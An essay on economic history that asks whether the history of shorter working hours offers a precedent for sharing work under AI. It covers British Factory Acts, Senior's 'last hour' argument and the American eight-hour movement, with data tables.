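# Whether the History of the 40-Hour Week, Overtime Pay and Unions Is a Usable Precedent for Sharing Work Under AI

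## The argument from history and the long record of working hours

The standard workweek is the number of weekly hours that law or custom treats as full-time. In the United States it is 40 hours, which is also the overtime threshold, the point after which employers must pay a higher hourly rate. The overtime rule doesn't cover exempt employees, many of them salaried professionals and managers. American factory workers in 1850 typically worked 65 hours or more a week. In the countries that industrialised first, the average worker's annual hours roughly halved between 1870 and 2000. Over the same period, unions won legal standing, governments passed laws on working hours, and output per hour rose many times over.

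Politicians, unions and AI companies now treat this history as a precedent, including in the 32-hour proposals of 2026 from Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI and others. They argue that machines raised the amount a worker could produce in an hour. A country that produces more per hour can have more goods, more free time or some of each, and for about a century workers and governments took part of the gain as free time. They expect AI to raise output per hour in intellectual work, meaning work that mainly produces analysis, writing, code, design or decisions, and conclude that workers and governments can again take part of the gain as free time. Many advocates add that if each person works fewer hours, the available work will employ more people, which economists call work sharing.

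Nothing in these steps makes the free time automatic. Skidelsky, in *How to achieve shorter working hours*, a 2019 report that the British Labour Party's shadow chancellor commissioned, puts the point carefully: productivity growth made shorter hours possible, while collective bargaining, voluntary choice and legislation brought them about. (Collective bargaining is negotiation of pay, hours and conditions between an employer and a union acting for its workers.)

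The hope for shorter working hours is much older than computers. Spencer (2026), in *Work time reduction*, traces it through three economists who shared the goal but disagreed about how to reach it. Karl Marx thought workers would have to force employers to shorten hours. John Stuart Mill looked to worker-owned firms and an economy that had stopped growing. John Maynard Keynes expected economic growth to shorten hours, and in 1930 he predicted a 15-hour week by 2030. The IMF's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026) puts the world average for people with jobs at 43 hours a week. Spencer wants shorter hours but doubts that AI will bring them without pressure. If AI destroys jobs, wages may fall, and cheap labour gives firms a reason to keep using people. Employers may also use AI to monitor staff and make them work harder.

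### A dated chronology

In the United States, the 40-hour week came about 150 years after the machines did, a gap that the usual summary leaves out. Most of the dates below come from an encyclopedia article on American working hours by the economic historian Whaples and from Gilmore's *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, a chapter for the OECD.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1790s | Samuel Slater builds the first American textile mills; in summer his workers labour from sunrise to sunset |
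| 1791 | Philadelphia carpenters strike for a ten-hour day and lose |
| 1802 | Britain limits pauper apprentices to 12 hours a day |
| 1833 | Britain limits factory children under 13 to eight hours |
| 1840 | President Van Buren orders a ten-hour day for federal manual workers |
| 1847–48 | New Hampshire and Pennsylvania make ten hours the legal day, but let employer and worker contract for more |
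| 1874 | Massachusetts passes the first enforceable American ten-hour law, for women only |
| 1886 | A national strike movement for eight hours collapses, after shortening the week for perhaps 200,000 workers |
| 1916 | Congress gives railway workers a basic eight-hour day |
| 1919 | Eight hours, six days a week, is now usual in American industry; most Western governments legislate an eight-hour day around this time |
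| 1926 | Henry Ford adopts the five-day week |
| 1933 | The US Senate passes a thirty-hour bill, 53 to 30; it never becomes law |
| 1938 | President Roosevelt signs the Fair Labor Standards Act on 25 June, with a 44-hour threshold |
| 1939 | The threshold falls to 42 hours in October |
| 1940 | The threshold falls to 40 hours in October |
| Early 1970s | Most developed economies have reached a five-day, 40-hour week |

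The 1938 law included the last American steps toward the 40-hour week from the start, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Celebrating 75 Years of the Fair Labor Standards Act*. Amidon's *New Floors and Ceilings in the Minimum Wage* (1939) reported the 42-hour stage as it took effect. At first, the law applied only to industries that together employed about a fifth of the labour force, according to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*.

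The long fall in weekly hours from 65 or 70 was over before the 40-hour rule began, which further complicates the popular story. In the series that Whaples reports, the average factory week in 1940 was 37.6 hours, because employers had cut hours in the Depression. The rule could still help people who worked much longer weeks than the average, and hours might well have climbed higher after the war without it.

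### What the figures show

The best-known long series for whole economies comes from Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*. These are their estimates of hours per worker per year:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
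| Netherlands | 3,274 | 2,942 | 2,233 | 2,156 | 1,709 | 1,352 |
| Sweden | 3,436 | 2,745 | 2,152 | 2,009 | 1,683 | 1,645 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 2,023 | 1,837 | 1,797 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Average, 14 countries | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,874 | 1,627 |

"Roughly halved" is accurate for average working hours, which fell 48 per cent. It overstates the fall in the United States, which was 39 per cent, and understates the falls in Germany and the Netherlands. About a third of the 130-year drop came in the sixteen years between 1913 and 1929. Output per hour grew more evenly, so something besides productivity must have determined the timing.

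Gilmore's data on the manufacturing week, about 4,300 observations from 120 countries or territories, have the same kink. The Western European average fell from 63 hours in the 1870s to 56 in the 1910s, then to 48 in the 1920s. It reached 41 in the 1970s and 38 in the 2000s. The combined average for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand was 40 hours in both the 1950s and the 2000s.

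Annual working hours in Europe and the United States diverged after about 1970, but the length of the working week explains little of the gap. Europeans took their extra free time as holidays. In 2000 a German worker had 42.5 days of vacation and public holidays, while an American had 20. Huberman and Minns calculate that days off explain 45 per cent of the gap in annual hours between the two countries and the shorter week about 5 per cent; the rest comes from differences in who takes part in the labour force. They also think the divergence started earlier than it seems. The American work year in 1910, when income reached $5,000 a head, was 30 per cent longer than the French work year in 1950, when France reached the same income.

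Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026), in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, find that about half of the 1990s difference in working hours between Americans and non-Americans has since reversed. They measure hours per person, including people without jobs. They attribute the American decline since 2000 mainly to the growth of government health benefits for the non-employed, an explanation based on whether people work rather than on a shorter standard workweek.

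### How far to trust the early numbers

The figures become less reliable the further back they go. Two federal surveys, the Weeks Report and the Aldrich Report, cover American factories before 1890. For 1860, one gives 62 hours a week and the other 66, and both relied on firms whose records had survived, which may not have been typical. For other countries, scholars long used a series by the economist Angus Maddison, who assumed that everyone worked British hours. Huberman's *Working Hours of the World Unite?* replaced that assumption with evidence for 1870 to 1900 and found that hours were very long in most countries, the exceptions being Britain and Australia.

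Evidence on working hours before 1870 is thin. Gilmore's Western European average rises from 65 hours in the 1820s to 77 in the 1830s, but there are only two observations for the 1820s and fifteen for the 1830s, so much of the increase may reflect which places left records. Independent evidence, including Hans-Joachim Voth's estimates for England, also suggests that hours rose early on, but the increase in Gilmore's average is too uncertain to base the argument on.

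The near absence of farm work from these series matters more. Whaples cites an estimate by the economist Robert Margo that annual hours across the American economy probably rose by about 10 per cent over the nineteenth century, even as the factory week shortened, because people were leaving seasonal farm work for year-round jobs.

Up to 1950, Huberman and Minns measure the hours of full-time production workers. From 1950, they divide total hours by all workers, including part-timers. They compare the two methods for Denmark and find a difference of 17 hours a year in 1950 and 161 in 2000. Some of the decline after 1950 therefore reflects growth in part-time work, and full-time workers' annual hours fell by less than the table suggests.

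Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) concludes that the change in working hours over time is much larger than the margins of error, and that seems right. A four-hour disagreement between surveys is small compared with a fall of 25 hours a week, but it could undermine a confident claim that one law or one strike was the turning point.

These series all count hours per worker. In *Global Working Hours*, Gethin and Saez (2025) instead measure hours across all adults aged 20 to 59. They find that in many countries the rise in women's employment has offset the fall in men's hours, so paid work per adult has barely changed. A household in which one person once worked 60 paid hours a week may now have two people working a total of 75.

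### Higher pay, organised pressure and law

The simplest explanation for shorter hours is higher pay. If a worker earns $10 an hour and works 60 hours a week, she makes $600. When her hourly pay doubles to $20, she could keep her hours and make $1,200, but she cuts them to 45 and makes $900. She then has 50% more money than before and fifteen more hours off. Better-paid people tend to take some of the gain as free time, which economists call the income effect. The substitution effect works in the opposite direction, because each hour off now costs her $20 in lost pay instead of $10. Over the long run, the income effect has been stronger.

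Historically, though, hours have responded to pay much less than in the example. In data for 1870 to 1900, Huberman and Minns find that 10 per cent higher pay went with a working week about 1 per cent shorter, or some 35 minutes. At that rate, doubling our worker's pay would shorten the week from 60 hours to about 56. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, find a slightly larger response over 1800 to 2025, with hours falling by 0.15 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in productivity. They estimate that productivity rose 24-fold worldwide, and over a rise that large even this small response reduces hours to about 62 per cent of their original level (24 to the power of −0.15). This is the basis for their claim that people took 35 to 40 per cent of the productivity gain as free time, measured against what unchanged hours would have produced.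 On the same measure, the worker in the example takes 25 per cent, or $300 out of a possible $1,200.

Working hours also seem to respond less to income as countries get rich. Gilmore finds that hours drop quickly with income until GDP per head reaches about $20,000, after which the manufacturing week stays close to 40 hours regardless of income. This is probably the strongest evidence in the historical record against expecting AI-driven growth to shorten the week by itself.

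Andreescu and colleagues doubt that workers chose their hours. Employers mostly set them, and one person who wants a shorter week usually cannot get it alone. They prefer to speak of a "political" elasticity. They point out that most of the decline in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were strong, and that it went further in Europe than in the United States. After 1980, as unions weakened, hours responded less to productivity. On this account, the second cause, organised pressure, caused the decline that the textbook attributes to preference. The effect of such pressure depends on bargaining power, which is what workers can make an employer or government concede because it would lose something by refusing. Skidelsky notes that the large British cuts in hours in 1919 and in the decades after the Second World War came when unions were strong.

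The timing fits, but much else changed between 1860 and 1980, including pay, which grew faster than Western workers had ever seen. Whaples attributes more of the American decline in hours around the First World War to wages than to unions. The statistical evidence that labour's strength shortened hours is also weaker than its proponents suggest. Huberman and Minns find no significant effect of union membership before 1913, when few workers belonged. They do find an effect of voter turnout, though it is significant only at the 15 per cent level. They estimate that the Dutch week in 1880 would have been about two hours shorter if turnout had been 65 per cent, as in France, rather than 20 per cent. They write that labour power cut the working week between 1970 and 2000, but the union coefficient printed in their table for weekly hours is positive, which would mean slightly longer weeks.

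Law is the third possible explanation for shorter hours, and the hardest to separate from the other two. The American ten-hour laws of the 1840s changed little because any employer could contract around them. Comparing countries suggests that the eight-hour laws after the First World War were less effective than they appear. Neither Britain nor the United States ratified the eight-hour standard of the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919. Yet between 1913 and 1929 the working week fell by 9 hours in Britain and 10 in the United States, compared with 11 in Germany and 14 in France. Legislation may explain some of the difference between these countries, but it cannot explain the part of the decline that also occurred in countries without it.

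Present-day comparisons between countries give more support to the view that law reduces working hours. Gethin and Saez find that people work less where taxes on labour are higher, but that the link disappears once they allow for hours regulations and the size of the formal economy. This is a correlation, and voters who want leisure may elect governments that regulate hours. Still, it suggests that rules on working time have an effect on hours that pay and taxes do not explain.

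Huberman and Minns argue that the same forces have shaped working hours throughout. They fit a simple model, based mainly on pay, to the hours of 1870 to 1900, and use it to predict the working week a century later to within 10 per cent of the actual figure. This is the best quantitative support for treating the past as a guide. But 10 per cent of a 40-hour week is four hours, or half a working day, and the model does not capture the point at which Americans began to work longer weeks than Europeans.

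### Three tests for the precedent

Whether the history is usable under AI depends on three things, which each historical and present-day case can help to settle.

The useful evidence on what shortened working hours comes from timing and from comparing workers covered by a law or agreement with similar workers who were not. A law passed after hours had fallen did not cause the fall, and a strike wave during a labour shortage may have won what employers were about to concede.

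Workers whose week fell from 60 hours to 45 got richer and had more free time, but they gave nobody else a job. Shorter hours redistribute work only if people without enough of it take up the hours that others give up. Assuming that this happens one for one is the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of thinking that an economy contains a fixed amount of work to divide. Shorter hours redistribute income if weekly pay holds up at the owners' expense, which would tend to raise the labour share, the part of national income that goes to pay for work. Advocates of the precedent often want more leisure, redistributed work and redistributed income all at once, but a case that delivered one of them is weak evidence for the others.

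The causes that shortened working hours in the past may not operate when machines do intellectual work. The income effect depends on rising hourly pay, but if software can do a job for less than a person, output per hour can rise while pay does not. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers' labor. A law can still be effective when workers have neither rising pay nor the leverage to strike, provided a government will pass it and it covers the right people. The American overtime rule does not cover exempt employees, so lowering the 40-hour threshold alone would leave out many of the professionals whose work AI is becoming able to do.

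## British textile mills, where hours rose before the law cut them

Britain mechanised cotton spinning early, but the rise in output per hour did not by itself shorten the working week. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. It took 2,000 hours on the mule, a spinning machine that Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, and about 300 on the powered mules of 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. The mills generally ran for 70 to 80 hours a week until Parliament began to limit working hours, and women and teenagers got a fixed ten-and-a-half-hour day only in 1850.

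Mill owners had a reason to keep their mills running, because idle equipment earned nothing. Nassau Senior's *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837) reported that owners usually had four pounds invested in buildings and machinery for every pound in materials and wages. One owner told Senior that a labourer who lays down his spade idles eighteen pence of capital, while a worker who leaves the mill idles £100. The earliest mills had run around the clock.

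### Working time from court witnesses

*The Longest Years* (Voth 2001) estimates working hours outside the mills from the records of criminal trials. Witnesses in London and northern England routinely told the court what they had been doing when they saw the crime. Voth treated each statement as a random check on how somebody was spending the day, much as modern researchers ask volunteers to note what they are doing when a pager beeps. If people sleep for eight hours, and 45 per cent of the witnesses from the other sixteen were at work, the average working day is 7 hours 12 minutes. Crimes cluster at certain times, so Voth gave more weight to statements from hours with fewer crimes.

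By this method, men worked 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. Voth gives the most likely rise from 1760 to 1830 as 23 per cent, although 780 extra hours on a base of 2,576 is 30 per cent. His 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 55 per cent, partly because he had only 194 witnesses for 1830. He also calculates that the extra work cancelled out the gain in living standards, because consumption per head hardly changed over the period once he subtracts the value of lost leisure.

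Court records overrepresent people who worked in trade, because thieves target shops and shopkeepers are often at work when they witness a theft, whereas a weaver indoors at a loom rarely sees one. In Voth's London sample for 1830, 23 per cent of the witnesses worked in trade, compared with 13 per cent of London's workers in the 1841 census. The resulting error could be large. Among London women in the court records of the 1750s, leaving out activities closely tied to the crime cuts estimated working time from 3,070 hours a year to 2,298. The bias matters less for estimating changes over time if it stayed about the same. Also, London women's paid hours rose by only 3 to 10 per cent between the 1750s and 1830, so the large increase may have been confined to men.

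The increase may also have had little to do with mills. When Voth divides his witnesses by occupation, hours rise in farming and trade and services, but fall in manufacturing, from 3,614 in 1750 to 3,430 in 1830. The groups are small, with 56 and 68 witnesses in manufacturing, so even the direction of change is uncertain. His evidence supports the view that men worked longer as Britain industrialised, but not that machines lengthened the hours of people already in manufacturing. Carolyn Tuttle cites an earlier historian, Ivy Pinchbeck, who thought hours had been just as bad in the older cottage industries.

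### The handloom weavers

Cheap machine-spun yarn at first benefited handloom weavers, most of whom worked at home. In their best years, from about 1780 to 1800, they reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. In 1806 they still averaged 240 old pence (20 shillings) a week, about twice what a cotton factory worker earned. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, a fifth less than the factory worker's 124. (Acemoglu and Johnson give the gap as more than 25 per cent, but that is how much more the factory worker earned.) By the 1830s, weavers were working perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for even less money. As the rate for a piece of cloth fell, families worked longer to buy the same food, which is the income effect in reverse.

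Power looms, the weaving machines used in factories, probably explain less of the early fall in weavers' pay than is usually thought. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Factory weaving employed about 11,000 people in 1820, while 240,000 still worked on handlooms. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and 56,000 more people were doing it in 1820 than in 1806, even though pay had collapsed. The growing number of weavers must have caused some of the fall in pay before machines did most of the weaving. The machines then improved, and by the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

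Some weavers stayed because they hated factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. The cotton factories were not hiring fast enough to absorb them, and no other industry was booming in Lancashire, where many of them lived.

### Why Ricardo changed his mind

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his *Principles of Political Economy*, in which he said his opinion had changed considerably. In a letter that June he wrote that if machines could do everything workers did, there would be "no demand for labor".

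His first view fitted what had happened in spinning. Machines took work from hand spinners, but they also made yarn so cheap that weaving expanded and gave many of the spinners new jobs. When weaving was mechanized too, workers had no comparable trade to move into.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. He had already rejected the theoretical case against it in 1817, when John Barton put it to him. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined its committee on the Poor Laws, which was hearing evidence that many workers could not live on their wages. That August, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, the authorities violently broke up a meeting in Manchester of perhaps 60,000 people calling for political reform, many of them angry about weavers' pay. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is plausible, but it rests on timing, since no one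 has found a letter or speech in which Ricardo gives this reason. Other economic historians see his chapter on machinery as less of a reversal, because he still expected machinery to raise saving and, eventually, the demand for labour.

### Why the gains took so long to reach workers

Acemoglu and Johnson begin with the idea that employers decide what to pay by considering how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product. A machine can lower the marginal product while raising output per worker. Suppose fifty people look after a hundred power looms. They make far more cloth per head than fifty handloom weavers, but a fifty-first attendant would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise wages to hire one.

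Pay can still rise if cheaper goods lead to hiring elsewhere, as they did when spinning was mechanised. It can also rise if technology creates new tasks that people, at least at first, do better than machines. Railways and heavy industry later created many such tasks, including repair, design and clerical work. But Acemoglu and Johnson find few new tasks of this kind before the 1830s, and such tasks were not widespread until after about 1850.

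The other part of their explanation is workers' weak bargaining power. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to raise pay or shorten hours. Mill owners in the same area informally agreed not to hire workers who had quit one another's mills, and the government did nothing to stop them. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824. After a wave of strikes, it passed a stricter law in 1825, which still let workers bargain together over pay and hours but punished them for intimidation or obstruction.

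Repeal did not rescue the weavers, whose average weekly pay had fallen to 75 pence by 1830. A right to bargain does little for people whose employers can get the work done more cheaply another way. Factory workers were in a stronger position because the mills could not run without them, yet Acemoglu and Johnson find that their real pay rose little between 1820 and about 1850.

Historians agree that weavers' pay collapsed, but they still argue about pay in the rest of the economy. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer a price index that leaves real wages roughly flat until the late 1820s or the 1830s. The economic historian Gregory Clark uses different prices and wages, and his series rises by 40 per cent between 1770 and 1833. Even Clark's series shows little increase until well into the 1810s.

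### The Factory Acts

The campaign for a ten-hour day brought together people who agreed on little else. Harbor, in *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850*, lists socialists, Chartists (who wanted votes for working men) and "Ultra Tories" among its supporters. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory evangelical, began writing to Leeds newspapers about children who worked from six in the morning until seven at night with thirty minutes for food, which he called slavery. Mill workers organised local Short Time Committees. Michael Sadler led the cause in Parliament until he lost his seat, and Lord Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury, took over in 1833.

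Adult men also had their own hours and jobs in mind. A public meeting in Leeds in 1831 made an early version of the work-sharing argument, resolving that a legal limit would spread work more widely by "calling into employment many adult males". Harbor suggests that the protection of children was a smokescreen for this aim. That seems too strong for such a mixed movement, but the two aims did fit together. Many members of Parliament would not interfere with the hours of men, whom they regarded as free to make their own bargains, but they would protect children. A man working a spinning mule needed children to help him, up to nine on the newer machines, so if the children went home, he would have to stop too.

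In 1833 Parliament banned textile mills from employing children under nine. Children aged nine to twelve could work no more than 48 hours a week and had to attend school for at least two hours a day, according to EBSCO's *Factory Act*. Teenagers under 18 could work up to 12 hours a day. Unlike earlier laws, the 1833 act also created a small force of government inspectors with the right to enter any factory.

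The weakness of the 1833 Act was that it let employers schedule these hours anywhere between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Parliament had expected mills to use two sets of children, one after the other. Some owners instead brought children in for a few hours, sent them away and called them back later, with different groups on different timetables. Each child worked the legal number of hours but might be at or near the mill for fifteen, and owners could keep the men working throughout. An inspector could easily see whether a mill was running, but not how long a particular girl had been at her machine. The older history *Factory Act Legislation* describes inspectors telling the Home Secretary in 1844 that the law could not be administered.

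That year Parliament cut children's work to six and a half hours a day, with three hours of school, and gave women the same 12-hour limit as teenagers, according to UK Parliament. In 1847 John Fielden, a member of Parliament, won the Ten Hours Act for women and young people aged 13 to 18. A slump helped him because many mills were already on short hours for lack of orders, so their owners could hardly argue that shorter hours were impossible.

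When trade revived in 1849, some owners brought back the relays and spread women's and teenagers' ten hours over a day of up to fifteen. Parliament ended this in 1850 with a compromise that let women and teenagers work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. That made the working day ten and a half hours, half an hour longer than the campaigners had won in 1847. Ashley accepted the extra half-hour as the only way to get rid of the relays, but others in the movement were unhappy about it. The new rule left out children, so mills could still use them to help the men after the women had gone home. Parliament closed that gap in 1853.

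None of these Acts limited the hours of adult men, but according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, ten and a half hours soon became customary for them too. The campaigners' plan had worked, about twenty years after they began. It is much less clear whether the plan led mills to employ more men, as the Leeds meeting had hoped. Relays let mills avoid hiring more by keeping the same men at work for longer.

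### Senior's last hour

The best-known argument against the ten-hour day came from Senior, a professor of political economy at Oxford, who claimed that a mill made all its net profit in the last hour of the day. In his example, an owner invests £80,000 in a mill and its machinery and £20,000 in materials and wages, and sells £115,000 of goods a year. The day lasts 11½ hours, or 23 half-hours, so each half-hour produces £5,000 of the year's sales. Senior assigns the first twenty half-hours, worth £100,000, to replacing the owner's capital, and the next one to wear on the machinery. The last two produce the £10,000 profit. He concluded that the profit would vanish if the mill closed an hour earlier.

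The mistake is in the £100,000, which is the annual bill for cotton, coal and labour. Senior himself wrote that the £20,000 for materials and wages comes back as sales every two months or so, and five such returns a year make £100,000. A mill that runs for less time uses less cotton and coal. The owner does not have to replace an £80,000 mill every year, and the £5,000 for wear already covers its deterioration.

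The table reworks Senior's example for a day one hour shorter, with prices and output per hour unchanged, as he assumed. In the last column, the owner also keeps weekly pay unchanged, if wages make up £20,000 of the £100,000.

| | 11½ hours | 10½ hours, Senior's reasoning | 10½ hours, wages fall with hours | 10½ hours, same weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
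| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £91,300 | £93,000 |
| Wear on machinery | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | £0 | £8,700 | £7,000 |

Senior's result depends on the mill buying as much cotton for the shorter day as for the longer one. He added £2,600 to working capital for a 13-hour day, and DeLong, in *Senior's 'last hour'*, identifies the blunder as his failure to make the same kind of adjustment when hours went down. Marx had made much the same point in *Capital Volume One*, arguing that a mill working shorter hours uses up less cotton and machinery. He also quoted a factory inspector who remarked in 1855 that, if Senior had been right, every cotton mill in the country would have been running at a loss since 1850. According to Marx, Senior later became an energetic supporter of factory laws.

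The owners had a better argument than the one Senior made famous. In the corrected figures, profit still falls by 13 per cent if wages fall with hours and by 30 per cent if they do not. About three-quarters of British cotton output went abroad, and Senior feared that higher prices would lose those markets to foreign mills working thirteen hours a day or more. Leonard Horner, a factory inspector who disputed many of Senior's facts, agreed with him in 1837 that a ten-hour day would be disastrous. The worry was reasonable, but the industry survived the Act. By 1870 Britain had the shortest work year of the countries compared in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, so foreign competition had not forced its hours back up.

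### Did the Acts change anything?

Some economic historians think Parliament mostly confirmed a change already under way. Tuttle and Simone Wegge argue that child labour in Britain peaked in the 1830s, before the first enforceable law, which they date to 1847 (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2024). Two surveys of cotton mills are consistent with an early decline. In 1788 children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered equipment in 143 water mills. In 1835, before the 1833 Act had taken full effect, people under eighteen made up 43 per cent of the workforce in 982 mills. On this view, better machinery and rising adult pay took children out of the factories.

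You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, matched children named in the records of two cotton businesses to the 1851 census and found that the census had missed about a third of children's factory employment. They conclude that neither new technology nor the early Factory Acts quickly reduced child labour in the mills, which kept relying on children until at least the middle of the nineteenth century.

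But the number of children at work is a separate question from the length of the day, and the law probably deserves most of the credit for shorter hours in textile mills. The best evidence is that in 1849 employers organised relays of workers to get around the ten-hour limit. They would not have gone to that trouble if competition and rising pay had already produced a ten-hour day. The slump had shortened hours only while orders were low. Senior, who opposed further limits, also credited an earlier law, Hobhouse's Act, with cutting the mills' week to 69 hours.

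The Acts covered only textiles, so their effect on the country as a whole was much smaller. Voth cites an estimate of 3,185 hours a year for British workers in 1856, about 5 per cent below his own figure for 1830. That difference is well within his margin of error.

### What the delay means for the precedent

Seventy years passed between Crompton's mule and the 1850 Act, which gave women and teenagers a fixed working day. The weavers whose pay collapsed after 1806 mostly got nothing from the Act, because it shortened the day for people who had factory jobs. Even if this case shows that machines eventually bring more free time, the people who lose their work may not be the ones who get that time.

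Advocates of the precedent can reply that politics caused much of the delay. Most British workers could not vote, unions were illegal for a quarter of a century, and Parliament had to learn by trial and error how to inspect factories. A modern democracy already has broad suffrage, legal unions and factory inspection, so it could act much sooner. This is a good reason not to expect another seventy-year wait, although the weavers' experience after 1824 suggests that legal rights do little for workers whom employers no longer need.

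The way the Acts worked is harder to apply to AI. Parliament limited the hours of women and teenagers but never regulated men's hours. Men's hours fell too because the machines could not run after the women and teenagers had gone home. A limit on human working hours would not stop software that can do the job unattended.

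## The American eight-hour day and Ford's five-day week

American campaigners also turned to the law, but for decades got very little from it. Soon after the Civil War, eight states made eight hours the legal working day. Like the ten-hour laws of the 1840s, these laws let an employer and a worker agree on a longer day, and hours fell in only a few places, according to Whaples. In Chicago the new law set off parades and a general strike, followed by riots and martial law.

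*Economic essays*, an older volume in honour of the economist John Bates Clark, traces nearly all of the eight-hour movement's ideas to the 1860s and early 1870s. The movement's leading thinker, the Boston machinist Ira Steward, believed that workers with more free time would want more things and insist on the wages to buy them, and that their spending would end unemployment. His wife Mary put it in a slogan, "decreasing the hours increases the pay". Most workers were unwilling to count on wages rising, and few wanted eight hours at the old hourly rate, because going from ten hours to eight meant losing a fifth of a day's pay.

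The factory week got shorter, but slowly until the First World War. The figures up to 1890 come from the Aldrich Report, and the later ones come from the census of manufactures.

| Year | Average factory week, hours | Stage of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 66.0 | Before the eight-hour laws |
| 1870 | 63.0 | After the first state eight-hour laws |
| 1880 | 61.8 | Before the strikes of 1886 |
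| 1890 | 60.0 | The carpenters strike |
| 1899 | 59.6 | Few workers have legal limits |
| 1909 | 57.3 | States are limiting women's hours |
| 1914 | 55.5 | Last census before the wartime boom |
| 1919 | 51.3 | After the wartime gains |
| 1929 | 50.6 | Three years after Ford's five-day week |

The three-hour drop in the 1860s is doubtful. The Weeks Report has the week falling by less than an hour in that decade.

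### The strikes of 1886 and 1890

In 1884 a weak federation of unions resolved that from 1 May 1886 workers would leave work after eight hours. The idea caught on through the Knights of Labor, a growing organisation that took in unskilled workers. Its leader, Terence Powderly, thought a general strike was rash and sent a secret circular against it. He reasoned that badly paid workers wanted shorter hours only at the same daily pay, which employers would not or could not give. Some strikers insisted on ten hours' pay for eight hours' work, while others would settle for eight hours' pay.

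On 4 May someone threw a bomb at the police during a rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square, killing several officers. By Whaples's count, nine strikers died in Milwaukee when police tried to break up roving pickets. Much of the public then turned against the eight-hour organisers as well as the radicals, and the movement collapsed. But about 200,000 workers kept a shorter week, many of them in New York and Cincinnati.

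The American Federation of Labor, which replaced the Knights as the main union body, tried a more limited plan. Each year it would choose one trade to strike for the eight-hour day and collect a strike fund from the unions that stayed at work. The carpenters went first, in 1890, and nearly 100,000 workers won the eight-hour day. Other unions then declined to take their turn, and the federation gave up the plan.

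Construction workers continued to work much shorter weeks than factory workers, averaging 45 hours in 1910 against 57 in manufacturing. The gap is some evidence that a well-organised trade could win short hours decades early, but carpenters were also skilled and harder to replace at short notice than cotton mill workers.

### State limits, the Adamson Act and the war

Between 1900 and 1920 the share of American employees covered by state limits on hours rose from 4 to 12 per cent. Most of these laws protected women and children, whom judges thought unable to bargain with employers as equals. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down New York's ten-hour limit for bakers, but three years later it upheld Oregon's limit for women.

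Where a limit did apply, it could shorten the week for a whole town. In 1914, 90 per cent of workers in Fall River, a Massachusetts textile city, worked exactly 54 hours a week, the legal maximum for women. In 1919, after the maximum had fallen to 48 hours, 97 per cent worked 48. Whaples (1990), in *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919*, takes this as a sign that employers had to obey the limit. The pattern resembles that in British mills, where men went home when the women did. Across American cities, though, Whaples finds that state limits made little difference to average hours once he allows for other influences. Legislators may often have acted after hours had fallen.

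The first big federal success came in 1916, when the railway unions prepared to stop the country's trains and Congress passed the Adamson Act to prevent the strike. The act gave railway workers a "basic" eight-hour day. The normal day's pay covered eight hours, and the railway had to pay extra for any time beyond that, but workers could still stay longer. Employers often complained that campaigns for shorter hours were really campaigns for higher pay, since workers would happily stay on at the overtime rate. The complaint had some merit under a basic day, which shortened hours only if the extra cost persuaded the employer to send people home.

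During the First World War, factories were badly short of workers, immigration almost stopped, and the federal government intervened in labour disputes on a large scale for the first time. Its National War Labor Board made 384 awards directly covering about 600,000 manufacturing workers, and when hours were in dispute it almost always granted the basic eight-hour day. The factory week fell by more than four hours in five years, compared with less than five hours in the 25 years before 1914.

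### How Whaples divides up the fall in hours

Using records from 274 cities and 118 industries, Whaples estimated that about half of the wartime fall in working hours came from the economic boom, which raised real wages by more than 18 per cent between 1914 and 1919 and drew new people into factory work. He attributed about a fifth to reduced immigration, which left employers with fewer people willing to work very long hours, and about a seventh to growth in union strength. Electrification and legislation had smaller roles.

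By these shares, the boom accounts for about two hours of the 4.25-hour fall between 1914 and 1919, immigration for about 50 minutes and unions for about 35 minutes.

A breakdown like this takes two steps. The first is to compare places, asking whether hours fell more in cities where, say, unions grew more, when wages, immigration and everything else on the list changed by the same amount. Suppose the comparison shows that a ten-point rise in the share of workers in unions goes with a week one hour shorter. The second step is to multiply by what happened nationally. If union membership rose by six points, unions get the credit for 0.6 hours, which is about a seventh of 4.25. (The ten points and the six points are invented.)

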